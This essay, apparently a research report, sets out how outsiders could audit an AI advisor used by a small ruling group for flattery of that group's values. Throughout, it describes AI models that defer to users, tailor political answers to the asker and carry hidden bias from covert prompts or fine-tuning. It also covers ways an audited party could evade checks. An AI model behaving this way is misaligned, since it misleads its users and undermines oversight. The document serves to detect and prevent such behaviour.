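# External Auditing of the AI Advisors That Rulers Consult About Their Own Values

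## Rulers, AI advisors and reflection on values

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give advice on moral and political questions as well as practical ones. People in power can consult them, including about what their own values should be. In an external audit of such an advisor, outsiders examine whether its answers lean toward what the people in power already believe. Nobody appears to have carried one out yet. The evidence on how an audit might go comes from related work: experiments in which researchers hide a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it, studies of flattery in chatbots, and older kinds of public and private auditing.

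Suppose a council of seven people controls a country, and no election, court or rival army can overturn its decisions. The members won power on a founding ideology and are now drafting a constitution. One article would bind all later generations to the ideology and forbid anyone to amend it. Some members are uneasy, so the council asks its AI advisor about the article. The advisor replies with four pages of history and moral philosophy and concludes that the article is wise, and the council adopts it.

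The advisor may have been right. It may also have reached that conclusion because someone had trained it on the council's speeches, or because the council had dropped an earlier advisor that kept objecting. The four pages could read the same in each case, so nobody inside or outside the council could tell which case applied from the text alone.

### Value reflection when few people decide

The uneasy members wanted value reflection, which means examining one's own values through argument, evidence and experience, with readiness to change them. Reflection may well leave those values unchanged. But if no reply from the advisor could have changed the council's views, the council was seeking a justification rather than reflecting. The members' prior views are the values and moral beliefs they held beforehand. The council is a ruling group, meaning the one or few people who use the advisor and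 whose decisions outsiders cannot easily overturn.

A bad argument that persuades one member of a seven-person council can settle the matter for everybody, including people not yet born, whereas in a large electorate it would change one vote. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related point with rough numbers. If one person in 10,000 is strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, whatever those turn out to be, a council of seven has less than one chance in a thousand of including such a person, while a body of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The rate is a guess, and the essay's range runs from one in four to one in a million. Unless the true rate is near the high end of that range, a small group that ends up with good values will probably have got there by changing its mind, so much depends on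 which people or AI advisors it argues with.

Forethought also expects reflection to improve when powerholders face equals who disagree with them, with most of the gain coming from the move from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred. This estimate assumes that the powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly selected humans do. Groups that seize power together tend to be more alike than that, so seven old comrades would count as fewer than seven powerholders.

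### How an advisor comes to agree

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. Developers then train the model on an enormous quantity of writing. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings. For the ratings, people or other models compare two answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred one more probable.

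Flattery can enter at this stage without anyone intending it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite earlier evidence that raters may favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. The result is usually called sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of its independent judgement, though researchers define the term in several competing ways. The narrower concern with a ruling group's advisor is bias toward the group, a shift in the advisor's answers toward the group's prior views that arguments and evidence do not explain. The advisor here means the whole system that the group consults, including its memory, search sources and any output filters. A group can acquire a biased advisor through fine-tuning, prompting or selection.

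Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The group's engineers take a working model (the base model), assemble a few thousand conversations in which an assistant defends the ideology, and train the model on them until it defends the ideology without being asked. A later conversation may not reveal this change, because it is stored in billions of numbers that no one can read like a document.

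Whoever runs an advisor can change its behaviour without changing its weights by giving it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt can say that the founding principles are settled, and the person asking the question may never see it. Naveed and Fain measured how much such prompts can change a model's answers. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions: a system prompt asking for accuracy and independent judgement, one asking for gentle support, one asking the model to agree even if that made its answers less accurate, and no such instruction. One test presented the same moral conflict from each side and counted how often the model cleared both parties. Another posed factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. A third tested general knowledge.

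| System prompt | Clears both sides of one conflict | Correct after repeated pushback | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19.4% | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| No special instruction | 24.6% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Gentle support | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Agreement first | 62.7% | 8.7% | 53.6% |

An examiner who tested only knowledge would have found the four systems equally able. Even without special instructions, the model matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions, where an even-handed model would score about 50%. A council that uses its advisor as the developer shipped it may therefore still get advice that favors the council's own views.

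A council can end up with an AI advisor that agrees with it even if nobody designs one to do so. The council tries several models, or several versions of one, and keeps whichever it finds most sensible. If members find agreement sensible, they will keep a model that agrees with them, and every member may sincerely believe that they chose on quality. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, argues that humans should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics. It concedes that people might not believe such AIs when their moral answers diverge from people's explicit beliefs. A council that reacted this way would look for another advisor.

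### What an external audit involves

External auditors come from outside the ruling group and report to someone other than the group. How much they can find depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. They might ask the council's question a hundred times, sometimes as a supporter of the ideology and sometimes as an opponent, and compare the replies. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer, and they can retrain copies of it. Access to the model does not by itself include the training data, the conversation logs or the list of models that the council tried and rejected, so auditors would have to obtain these separately.

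A regulator could require audits of commercial chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators require behavioural audits for sycophancy before companies release a model. A ruling group has no regulator above it, so protecting its auditors from dismissal is a separate problem.

### Will rulers get flattery, or want it?

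Forethought warns that someone who takes power single-handedly may be surrounded by yes-men who depend on them for everything and will not argue hard for different values. A small, like-minded group, such as officials from a single administration, could have much the same problem. Having other powerholders helps only if they talk to one another, and the essay notes that each might instead retreat into a bubble of dependent friends and sycophantic AIs.

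There are two reasons to hope that an AI advisor would be honest and that a ruler would listen. First, a system that can plan and invent better than human experts must be good at telling what is true from what merely sounds right, so it would be unlikely to flatter the ruler unless someone asked it to. Second, a ruler whom nobody can threaten has less to fear from criticism, and has decades in which to grow curious about whether the critics are right. Kings feared bad news because they had rivals, and courtiers lied to them because their livelihoods depended on the king's mood. A secure ruler could still order the advisor to soften its views, but that would be a deliberate act the ruler would remember, whereas people mostly deceive themselves without noticing.

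Much of this may hold for some future system, but the hopeful side concedes that it does not hold for present ones, and a council may write its unamendable article in its first year in office with whatever advisor it has then. The claim about rulers seems weaker. Security gives rulers one less reason to punish criticism but no reason to seek it, and people tend to drift away from those who raise painful questions. The argument from memory also doesn't cover selection, because a council that replaces its advisor with a more congenial one never gives an order to flatter that it could later remember.

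An advisor could also do damage when nobody wanted flattery and the developers meant well. Machine-learning systems often behave sensibly on inputs like those in their training and badly on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can even construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that look harmless but reliably fool a model. Human moral judgement may have a similar weakness, because people form their values in ordinary life, where they never face a question like whether to bind every future generation. An advisor that sincerely looks for the argument the council would find most convincing is doing something close to searching for the council's blind spots, and the argument it finds may be wrong and very hard to resist. People sometimes catch their own mistakes by reasoning slowly and explicitly, but they also tend to use such reasoning to justify conclusions they already want.

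Each view calls for a different audit. On Forethought's view, auditors should expect bias whatever the group intends, and should test the advisor's answers for it. On the hopeful view, the advisor would be biased only if someone ordered it, and the order should leave traces in system prompts and training data, so auditors could do most of their checking through a modest inspection of records. A ruler who wants the truth ought to welcome that inspection, since it would also catch an aide who had tampered with the advisor without being told to.

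Accidental corruption is harder for auditors to detect, because the records could show no wrongdoing even when the advice is harmful. Auditors would have to judge the arguments, and nobody has a reliable way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion by a good argument. If they looked only for bias toward the council's existing views, they might miss the harm, because a brilliant but bad argument can lead a council to adopt a view it had never held.

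### Whether users notice flattery

This would matter little if rulers could spot flattery themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, that bear on whether they can. The paper is an early version of the work behind the call for audits.

In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum, then rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. Those who read a reply siding with the poster rated themselves about two points higher, or 62%.

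In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of live chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A system prompt told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the reverse. Here the gap in conviction was about one point, or 25%, and people who talked to the flattering version were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

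In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues found no difference in how often people used such language about the flattering and critical models. That result matters most for audits, because if participants had recognised the flattery, they should have called the flattering model objective less often.

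The journal version, which *Science* published in March 2026, adds a third experiment and brings the total to 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the researchers detected no difference in how strongly flattery swayed them. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a neutral condition is a weakness. Everyone received either approval or condemnation, so the measured gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The study also dealt with personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a relative, which are very different from a ruler's decisions about a constitution.

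Politics is closer to the council's case, and the pattern there is similar. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants considered chatbots that validated their political views unbiased and chatbots that challenged them highly biased. One-sided facts drove the shift toward more extreme attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. An advisor that offers no validation could therefore still make attitudes more extreme by presenting one-sided facts.

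One-sided facts are hard to catch because each can be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models mathematically how they mislead a user whose current guess is h\*. An honest source provides examples d generated by the true process, with probability p(d | true process). A sycophantic source provides examples that would be likely if the guess were correct, with probability p(d | h\*). A rational user who mistakes the sycophantic examples for honest ones grows steadily more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

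To test the idea, researchers asked people to play a game in which they had to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was "even numbers". Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" and received 8, 10, 12 would take this as confirmation. Of those who worked with an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences that fitted the rule.

The evidence is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30 tasks, including investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Before anyone talked to an AI, they asked which way each person was leaning. Their chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared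 with people who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The effect was weaker, but not reversed, with a version instructed to flatter more.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the useful information in the advice outweighed its bias. This is a serious objection to assuming that a sycophantic advisor must leave its user worse off than no advisor. It is uncertain how far their finding applies to a ruling group. People who have argued about an ideology for twenty years probably have less to learn from a chatbot than people doing a laboratory task for the first time, so there would be less useful information to offset the bias. No experiment has tested this on people with long-held doctrines and real power.

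Their participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings. User studies by Naveed and Fain suggest a way to reconcile the two. People who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions, and also found it less respectful. The deliberately flattering versions scored no better than the uninstructed one. People seem to like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide, so a council choosing among advisors would tend to discard a noticeably independent one.

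*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed that it would validate any position and no longer knew which answers to believe. But noticing flattery may not protect users from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot, and showed some of them a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. The banner warned only of flattery in general, though, and did not change the chatbot. An auditor could list the objections that the council's advisor left out of its four pages, and could press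 for a different advisor.

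## What counts as flattering a group's prior views

Before auditors can fault the advisor's four pages, they need a standard for what an unflattering answer would have looked like. If they ask the advisor whether the constitution should forbid anyone to amend the article on the founding ideology, and it says yes, as most of the council already believes, they learn almost nothing from the agreement. The council may be right, in which case an honest advisor would agree with it. Or a member may have persuaded the advisor, perhaps by pointing out that the country's last three constitutions collapsed because each new majority rewrote them, and an advisor ought to change its answer when it hears a good argument.

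Auditors could look up the answer to an arithmetic question, but moral questions often have no agreed answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they built a grading scheme that treats agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction. The scheme labels factual claims as valid, invalid, unsupported and so on, and gives claims grounded in faith or values a separate label because evidence cannot verify them. That is sensible, but it leaves an auditor with no correct answer to compare with the advisor's on the question of the article.

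Counting how often an advisor changes its mind does not work either. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that what matters is how much support a model had for its new answer at the time, whether or not that answer was correct. On factual questions, they found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far more independent. But when a credible source made the same suggestions, half of which were correct, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus gave way less often even to sources it should have believed, so an advisor that never changes its answer may just be stubborn.

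### How researchers define sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on the subject and sorts the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy by target and openness. A model can defer to the user's positions, whether checkable claims or matters of opinion and value, or flatter the user as a person, through their traits or emotions. It can do either openly, or subtly through framing, omission and tone. The table shows how many papers cover each combination; some cover several.

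| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Subtle | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the risk to a council falls in the cell with 16 papers, which covers answers about values that leave out an alternative or hedge on only one side, without ever telling the council that it is right. The best-studied behaviour, giving up a correct fact under pressure, is fairly different. One benchmark ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered and another ranked it as the least, because they measured different behaviours. A finding of "no sycophancy" therefore means little unless the auditors specify which kind they looked for.

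The same researchers surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours count. On average, they rated subtle deference to a user's positions just as sycophantic as open deference. They rated subtle deference to the user as a person, such as a respectful tone, close to neutral. Most of the field would therefore support an auditor who counts one-sided evidence as flattery, but not one who objects to the advisor's politeness.

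A definition that does not depend on factual error comes from Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They require three conditions to hold together:

1. The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference or view of themselves.
2. The model shifts toward the cue, openly or by quietly accepting its assumptions.
3. The shift costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

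To judge the last condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different.

Suppose the advisor objects that later generations never consented to be bound by the article. A council member then remarks that the article will protect the people from their own forgetfulness, and within a minute of raising the objection, the advisor drops it. If nothing in the remark answers the objection, all three conditions hold. If the member had answered it, the third condition would fail, because the advisor would have learned a reason to change its view.

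This definition describes well what can go wrong in a conversation, but it does not quite fit a ruling group's advisor. People who disagree about the article will imagine different honest advisors, so their disagreement about values carries over to the third condition. The definition also applies only when the user gives a cue. An advisor that engineers have trained on the council's speeches was biased toward the group before the conversation began, and will praise the article even to a stranger who has expressed no view. Auditors therefore have to look for bias toward the group whatever its source, and replace the imaginary honest advisor with comparisons they can actually make. The three comparisons that follow are between people who ask, between arguments, and between models.

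### Whether the answer depends on who asks

When the arguments are the same, the advisor should give the same answer no matter who is asking. The auditors check this with an identity test, in which they ask the question about the article in identical words while posing in turn as a council member, an exiled opponent and a foreign law student. The advisor fails if it tells the council member that the article is wise and the exile that it is a grave mistake.

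Current models can fail this test badly. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree, and varied only an opening line about who was asking. Without the line, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the range fell to 14–43%.

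There may be no neutral asker from which to measure such shifts. When Törnberg and Schimmel did not say who was asking and had the models guess, the models nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Auditors who question the council's advisor in the style of an exam may also get the answer that auditors seem to want. They do better to compare its answers across several identities than to treat any one identity as the baseline.

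An opinion can be evidence. If someone who has governed for twenty years believes the article would keep the peace, an advisor might reasonably give that some weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third person's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The model may have good reason to shift its estimate a little toward the third person's opinion, but any further shift when the opinion is the user's is harder to defend.

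They also check each answer against the model's own stated estimates, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Say the advisor starts out 40% confident that such an article is wise. The auditors then tell it that a neighbouring state adopted a similar one and had fifty years of peace. The advisor puts the chance of such a record at 60% if these articles are wise and 30% if they are not. Its new confidence should be

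(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

Suppose the advisor answers 57% when the prompt contains no opinion, 62% when a third person favours the article, and 85% when the council member who is asking favours it. The 23-point difference between the last two answers can only be explained by who is asking. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and Atwell and colleagues tried it on judgements about whether an action was moral. They present it as a standard of coherence and make no claim about which moral answer is correct. They also expect that mentioning a third person's opinion hints at the user's own, so the difference may understate the flattery.

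An audit also has to count refusals as answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else. An audit that discarded refusals would have missed this difference. Averages can also hide tailoring, because an advisor that tells every member of a group yes and every exile no looks balanced on average.

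However, the identity test has a major weakness because an advisor that favours the council's ideology for every user passes it. Timoneda calls this pattern a fixed position, and it is often what people want. For example, five of the six systems in the experiment kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. But the test would not distinguish those systems from an advisor that praises the article to every user.

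### Whether both sides face the same scrutiny

The scrutiny test checks whether the advisor holds opposing arguments to the same standard. Suppose a defender of the article argues that the founders lived through tyranny and so see dangers that their grandchildren will forget. A critic argues that the founders have just won a struggle for power, and that their grandchildren will see the ideology more clearly. Both arguments rest on a claim about which generation judges better, so the advisor is applying a double standard if it demands historical evidence from the critic but accepts the defender's claim without any.

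A harsher version of the test swaps the ideology. The auditors describe the same article, in the same country, but now it protects the creed of the council's defeated rivals. An advisor that approves of the first article and condemns the second has to name a relevant difference between them. This can expose the fixed-position advisor that passed the identity test, because its answer changes with the ideology but not with the user.

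AI developers already test whether their models treat opposing political sides evenly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes sending a model pairs of requests on the same topic, one from each side. The company then compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two replies. A model would score low if it gave one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

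An advisor's judgment can depend on how an argument is presented as well as on its content. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models are more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raises it as a follow-up than when they see both positions at once. An advisor could therefore judge the two arguments about the article fairly when auditors present them together, and still give in to a member who argues back. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) had models settle factual bets between a user and a friend, and found that all four models leaned toward whichever answer came last. They favored the user more strongly when the user's answer came last. Auditors who always put the critic second would unknowingly give the critic a small advantage.

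An advisor can sound firm and still flatter whoever consults it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that researchers trained to argue about moral questions, using its own scores as the reward. The model became more decisive, but when it was given the same conflict from each side's perspective, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before the training.

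An advisor that scrutinizes both sides equally may still judge one more harshly, because that side may have worse arguments. Someone therefore has to judge whether the harsher treatment was deserved, and auditors should be slow to hand this over to another model. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), most of the models could not reliably tell strong arguments from weak ones. The scrutiny test also covers only the arguments included in it, so an advisor could weigh all of those fairly and still never raise the objection the council most needed to hear.

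### Whether the advisor departs from other models

For the panel test, the auditors put the question about the article, with the same background material, to several models that other organisations built and that the council did not help choose. Suppose four out of five conclude that a large majority should be able to amend the article, while the council's advisor concludes that nobody ever should. The advisor may have found something the others missed, so the disagreement alone is not a fault, but the advisor should be able to give the argument for its conclusion.

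The auditors can then show this argument to the panel and see whether the other models change their answers. They should not say where the argument came from, because Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed less with the same statements when told that a Chinese person had written them. If the argument persuades the panel, that is some reason to think the advisor reasoned its way to its answer, though not proof, since bad arguments can also persuade models. If the panel is not persuaded, the departure still needs explaining.

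The panel's weakness is that its members may share a bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found that the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The three come from different companies, but those companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to make models helpful. Standard statistics shows how much this costs. If the errors of *n* models all correlate at *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

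*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. With *r* at 0.78, a panel of five is worth about 1.2 independent models, and no number of additional models could bring it above 1.3.

These were forecasts, and some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the figure for moral questions could be quite different. Still, there is reason to expect some correlation. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied hiring decisions by ten model families and found that post-training, the later training on examples and ratings, made the models agree more with each other and could also align their biases.

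The panel test therefore measures how far an advisor departs from what AI models commonly conclude, which may differ from the truth. If a council's ideology matches the models' shared leanings, its advisor could be thoroughly biased and still show no departure. An honest advisor to a council from an unusual religious tradition could depart from the panel on half the questions. Requiring advisors to explain their departures gives the honest one some protection, provided the auditors are willing to consider the explanation.

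### Tailoring, and values declared openly

An answer can fit the user without being biased. A member might tell the advisor that they value national unity above individual liberty, and ask whether the article would serve unity. The advisor can reason from that value, just as a doctor can plan treatment around a patient's wish to stay at home. It should still mention any evidence that rigid constitutions provoke revolts, because that bears on unity. The advisor may openly change its premises to suit the user, but not the facts, the standard of reasoning or the relevant objections.

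What counts as flattery depends on the question. If the same member asks whether they are right to put unity above liberty, the advisor can no longer take that ranking for granted, because the member is asking about the ranking itself. Much of value reflection consists of questions like this. An advisor that remembers its users' values and bases every answer on them could therefore be nearly useless for reflection, even if it is very useful for drafting policy.

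Memory of the user can by itself make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Instructions raise a similar difficulty, because a speechwriter who drafts a defence of the article on request has not flattered anyone. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much a model's stated support for a factual claim shifts with the user's apparent belief, excluding prompts that contain new evidence. For instructions, it counts only cases in which the user clearly needs the truth. Even with that restriction, all 18 models deferred more when carrying out a task than when answering a question. Auditors could likewise ignore a speech for a rally, but they should count a briefing that the council will read before it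 votes, even if the council ordered the advisor to explain why the article is just.

A group may also declare its advisor's values. Religious bodies consult advisers who reason from their own doctrine, and this is not usually considered deception. Anthropic allows customers who build on its models to configure them with their own values, within its usage policy. Auditors should record a declared commitment separately from hidden bias, and check that the declaration describes what the advisor does and reaches the people who rely on its answers. If the declaration is only a line in a system prompt that the uneasy members have never seen, they have not been informed. Even an accurate declaration does not make the advisor independent, so the council could not cite the advisor's agreement as outside support for the article.

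### Whose morality the auditors apply

A council member could object that the audit is politics presented as science, because the auditors come from a culture that distrusts unamendable laws and will call any advisor biased if it defends one.

This objection would be decisive against an audit that graded the advisor's conclusions, but the three tests instead check whether the advisor is consistent and explains itself, and whether its makers disclose the values they built in. An advisor that defends the article can pass all three if it tells the exile what it tells the member, holds a rival's article to the same standard, and gives an argument where it departs from the panel, while an advisor that opposes the article can fail them.

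Part of the objection survives, though. In the case of the swapped ideologies, a believer will reply that the two articles are not alike, because the council's ideology is true and the rival's is false. The auditors have to decide whether that difference is relevant or only restates the prior view. They could insist on a reason that someone outside the ideology can assess, which seems fair because most of the audit's readers are outsiders. But this is a substantive demand, and some religious traditions would reject it.

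Choosing the panel and deciding how large a gap counts as failure also take judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that hardly any model would count as even-handed if compared on enough dimensions. It describes its own choice as a compromise. Scoring a single answer can be just as hard. The reply that Catalonia's status should be settled within the constitutional framework sounds neutral, but Timoneda's scoring rules class it as leaning toward union with Spain.

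Auditors cannot avoid such choices, but they can show how much their findings depend on them. If the advisor fails against one reasonable panel and passes against another, the auditors should report both results.

### What to fix in writing before testing

Auditors who set the threshold after seeing the answers could reach almost any verdict, perhaps without noticing. Timoneda guarded against this by publicly registering the systems, scripts and scoring rules before collecting any data, and by dating the two later amendments. An audit of a ruling group's advisor should fix at least the following:

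- the kinds of deference it covers, including omission and one-sided evidence;
- the exact questions and the identities that will ask them, with the order of the arguments balanced;
- what counts as a new argument, as opposed to the same view repeated with more force;
- how to score refusals and answers that take no side;
- the models on the panel, why the auditors chose them, and what background material they receive;
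- the size of gap that counts as failure on each test, and how to report mixed results;
- what counts as an adequate explanation, who decides, and some worked borderline cases;
- any values that the group has declared for its advisor.

The group should be able to comment on the scoring rules in advance, since it may spot a loaded one. It should not see the questions, because its engineers could train the advisor to answer them. The auditors can leave a sealed, dated copy of the questions with someone outside the group's control and publish it with the results.

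## What access auditors need, and how they confirm they have the right system

Even if auditors fix every question and threshold in advance, what they can learn depends on the access the council gives them. If the council gives them a login to the advisor for a week, they can run the identity, scrutiny and panel tests, which need only questions and answers. But if the advisor fails, they cannot tell whether someone trained it to favour the article, instructed it to, or chose it because it already did. They also cannot tell whether an advisor that passes is the one the council will consult after the audit.

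### What evidence each route leaves

The terms black-box and white-box come from software testing, which also recognises grey-box access between the two. For a language model, that could mean seeing the probability it gave to each possible next word. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied these terms to AI and added outside-the-box access, which is information about how people built and run the system, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

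Outside-the-box access matters most for detecting selection, because the weights can't reveal it. If the council tried nine models and kept the one that responded favorably to the article, that model is exactly as its developer released it, and the evidence of selection is in the eight models the council rejected.

| How the bias got in | What auditors need | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights of the advisor, the base model and any versions in between; the training conversations and ratings | When the answers about the article changed, and what material changed them |
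| Prompting | System prompts, memory, search sources and output filters, each with a dated history of changes | An instruction to treat the ideology as settled, or a search index that omits its main critics |
| Selection | A list of every model and version the council tried, with questions, answers and reasons for rejection | Whether the council tended to drop candidates that objected |

Auditors need the history of the prompts more than the current settings, because an engineer can delete a line from the system prompt the night before they arrive and restore it after they leave. They also need the history of the search sources, because an honest model that can find only approving accounts of the article will probably write an approving summary. Auditors with black-box access would struggle to locate a fault like this since, as Casper and colleagues point out, they cannot study a filter or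 any other component separately.

White-box access can also give auditors some evidence that a behaviour is absent, whereas questioning can only reveal cases where it is present. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy. Auditors train a small program, called a classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has come across as liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Auditors could use the same method to check whether an advisor distinguishes council members from exiles. However, a weak classifier could miss a distinction that is there. Finding one would prove little, because an advisor may register who is asking without changing its answer. Like the identity test, the method would miss an advisor that praises the article to everyone.

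The council may not have everything in the table. If its advisor runs on a company's servers, the company holds the weights and the earlier versions, and may be abroad. If the council built its advisor on a model that anyone can download, the auditors can get the base model themselves. The council may never have kept records of the candidates it rejected, because people trying out chatbots rarely take notes. Auditors should ask the council to start keeping such records before it chooses an advisor. If they arrive too late for that, they should report that they could not examine how the council chose its advisor.

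Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access by asking more questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their access, number of queries and size. One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The identity test also compares averages across groups, so auditors with only a login might do it well if they ask enough questions. The classifiers took just five inputs, so the figures will not carry over to a language model. Auditors also could not recover the list of rejected advisors by questioning the chosen one, however many questions they asked.

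### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of leading AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels by how far readers can rely on the findings. The costs below are loose estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Access | Duration | Cost | Ready | Cannot detect |
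|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use | Any deliberate concealment; practice that departs from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed systems; problems outside the samples |
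| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography |

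In a Level 2 audit, auditors spend months on the work, repeat some of the organisation's internal tests and interview staff in several departments. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the organisation is not actively deceiving them, so a council could pass while hiding a second advisor or handing over a cleaned-up set of prompts.

That assumption is reasonable in some cases, such as when the whole council invited the auditors because nobody knew whether the advisor favoured their views. Level 2 could then uncover carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between written policy and practice. Level 2 would be less suitable if the members suspected an aide of tampering, because the same aide might prepare the auditors' files.

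People outside the council, who will have to live under the article, need more than this. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high, as they surely are for a law that nobody can ever amend. A ruling group would therefore need level 4 to convince people who distrust it, but the designers of level 4 considered it infeasible when they described it.

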